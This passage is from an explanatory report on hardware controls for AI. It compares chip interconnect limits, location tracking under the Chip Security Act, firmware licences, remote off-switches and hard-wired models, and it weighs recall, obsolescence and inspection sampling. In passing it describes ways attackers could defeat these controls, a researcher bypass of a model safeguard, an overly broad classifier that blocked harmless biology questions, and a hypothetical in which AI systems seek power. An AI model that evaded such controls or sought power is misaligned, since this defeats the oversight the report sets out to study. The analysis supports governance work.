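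Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so a regulator could restrict training by restricting the connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is for a manufacturer to assemble a fixed set of chips into a pod with fast connections inside it and only slow ones to the outside. Nobody is supposed to enlarge the pod afterwards, so this is the nearest of the proposals to a permanent limit. It is also awkward to run because chips in large clusters fail regularly and someone has to be able to replace them.

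The alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and a regulator or another trusted body could raise or lower the cap.

For both designs, O'Gara and colleagues concede that an attacker might tamper with the hardware to connect extra chips. An attacker might also compromise just a few devices and use them to connect pods, which would cost far less than altering every chip. Better methods of training over slow connections could weaken the limit without any tampering. Such a system could build on the circuits the H100 already has for encrypting some of its traffic, but both kinds of limit remain proposals.

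### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers have mostly been interested in where chips are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed AI chips that report their location, lock themselves if someone tampers with them and need periodic authorisation. According to the paper, these features would supplement export controls and reduce smuggling, but would not provide perfect security.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, addresses chip location. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or "ping-based" checks, in which a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip over fibre means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres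 away. Using several servers can narrow down the location.

The chip industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chip-tracking requirements are feasible, and the industry may itself be divided. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could meet such requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

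A House committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In December, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and although it was not yet law, the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

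A tracked chip can run any model its owner chooses. The bill would also require a government licence for remote access to AI chips, but this licence is a legal permission, not a file that the chip checks before it runs.

### Why none of these works like a yield setting

| Mechanism | What it fixes | Who could change it | Physical attack its authors concede | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Which model runs | Nobody without making a new chip, though users can add small weights | None discussed at launch | Built |
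| Security module | Whether the chip runs | The manufacturer or a regulator | A well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand | Proposed, though some parts exist |
| Firmware licence | How much computing the chip does | A regulator | Tampering with the meter and other hardware | Proposed for AI, though Intel sells licences for chip functions |
| Embedded off-switches | Whether the chip runs | Whoever holds the signing keys | Circuit editing, voltage disruption, factory back doors | Proposed |
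| Fixed pod | Which chips can exchange data quickly | Nobody, by design | Adding chips or bridging pods | Proposed |
| Adjustable cap | How many chips can work together | A regulator or another trusted body | Raising the cap or bridging clusters | Proposed |

A license for 10¹⁵ clock cycles determines only how long a chip works, not how capable a model it runs. One owner could use the cycles to run a chatbot from 2024 and another to run the best model available. Halving the allowance would give each of them half as many answers of the same quality. A B61 crew that selects 0.3 kilotons, by contrast, determines how much energy the bomb releases.

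Limits on linking chips come somewhat closer to fixing a model's setting in hardware, because a developer restricted to small clusters would struggle to train a leading model. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and O'Gara and colleagues intend such limits not to affect small-scale use. A pod too small to train a dangerous model might still be large enough to run a stolen one. The limits also become less effective as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

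A chip that limited capability directly would have to distinguish one kind of work from another, which designers avoid because it is difficult. In 2021 Nvidia restricted some of its graphics chips to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency, which required a way to recognise mining. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler than this, because the chip would only have to run or stop. Recognising a request for help with a virus is much harder than recognising mining, and AI companies use large classifiers for it.

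Petrie also suggests that future off-switches could restrict a chip to particular weights. A regulator could then approve only models that had passed its tests. This would be the closest of these proposals to a capability setting, but the chip would still only enforce somebody's judgement of what each model can do. Like a hash of the weights, this restriction also couldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

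Licences and off-switches also differ from the B61's dial because they can be operated remotely. A regulator could change the licence for one chip or a million from another continent. So although the lock is in the hardware, its designers deliberately leave the setting in software.

### The costs of fixing a setting

When researchers found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic retrained a classifier in about two weeks. If the safeguard had been part of a hard-wired model, Anthropic would have needed new chips. Taalas's two months covers only turning a model into hardware. The chips would still have to be manufactured in quantity, and every owner persuaded to swap, though owners might see no reason to. Until they swapped, the old chips would keep the same flaw.

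Add-on weights might repair some faults without a new chip, but an owner who can load them can also load ones that weaken a safeguard. The designer could allow only add-ons signed by the company, but the company could then change the model after the sale, which buyers might have chosen a hard-wired chip to prevent.

A fixed setting also preserves mistakes that block harmless work. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's overly broad biology classifier within two months. If the June version had been in hardware, a student asking about a biology course would have kept getting the weaker model's answers until someone replaced the chip.

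Licensed chips can cause other problems for their legitimate owners. Petrie notes that a flaw in the security blocks could stop authorised work, and that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never run again. O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms from enclosures that shut a chip down when they detect tampering. If each chip shut down by mistake once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. The enclosures could also keep technicians from reaching a broken chip.

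Obsolescence may be the largest commercial cost. A B61 can stay in service for decades because its targets change slowly. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score on its capabilities index rises by 16.6 points a year, so a chip that takes two months to make is almost three points behind when it is finished. At that rate, the 19 months between Llama 3.1 and the HC1 amount to about 26 points. Heise doubts whether this approach will be economical if every new model needs a new chip. But if Taalas is right about the cost, a company with a simple, steady task, such as sorting customer emails, could replace its chips every year or two and still save money.

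Obsolescence also weakens the safety argument for fixing the setting in hardware. A limit in a chip restrains people only while they use that chip. Someone who wants more capability than a two-year-old model offers will buy something newer, and the people the limit was meant to restrain are among those with the most reason to do so.

The designer also has to choose the limit before anyone fully knows what the model can do, since tests at release establish only the minimum it can do. If a company discovers six months after release that its hosted model can help someone make a weapon, it can tighten the setting that day. A company that has sold the model as a chip would have to get the chips back, a problem similar to that of open weights, which can't be recalled. A designer who guards against this by leaving out more of the model's knowledge will also remove useful abilities, and can't restore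 them if the danger turns out to be small.

Off-switches are meant for unexpected dangers. Petrie gives the example of a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of training AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. The authoriser could then stop issuing licences and the chips would halt within days, but a hard-wired model offers no such remedy.

### The gains

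In return, the owner of a hard-wired chip gets a model that nobody can change remotely. The vendor can't quietly replace it with a cheaper one or make its answers worse. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it feared its supplier might alter a model during an operation, and a hard-wired chip would remove that risk. An intruder in the vendor's network also couldn't raise the setting for millions of people.

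Governments would lose the same power. Washington's order of June 2026 took effect within hours because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own servers. Officials could not have enforced it that quickly on a hundred thousand chips in customers' offices. Whether this is a gain depends on whether one worries more about a dangerous model staying in use or about an official being able to switch off everyone's model.

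Licensed chips reverse this trade-off. A thief gains little from stealing them, because they stop working when their allowance runs out. But a hospital abroad that used them would depend on a foreign regulator to keep signing new licences. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators too much power to restrict chips could create new risks. Requiring several governments to sign each licence would make abuse harder, but it might also let one government hold up everyone's renewals, depending on how many signatures were required.

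Fixing the setting in hardware also helps inspectors, who can count chips and take them apart. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and a handful of companies make them. Tracking these chips is a much smaller task than tracking files across the internet. Arms control negotiators preferred to limit launchers for a similar reason.

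Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors would examine a random sample, as Petrie suggests. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain an unauthorised change, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 - (1 - f)^n.

| Altered chips | Chance of finding one in 300 | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |

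So inspecting a few hundred chips would probably reveal a factory that altered its output on a large scale, but could easily miss a small special batch. The inspectors would also have to recognise an alteration among tens of billions of transistors. On a Taalas chip they would at least know where to look for the model, if the two layers that change between designs are the ones that hold the weights.

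Sampling chips at the factory can't detect what owners do to them later, so CNAS combined its security module with tamper evidence and occasional inspections. Counting chips also controls a model only if no copies exist elsewhere. Even if inspectors accounted for every HC1 that Taalas ever made, Llama 3.1 8B would still be running on thousands of ordinary computers, because Meta published the weights.
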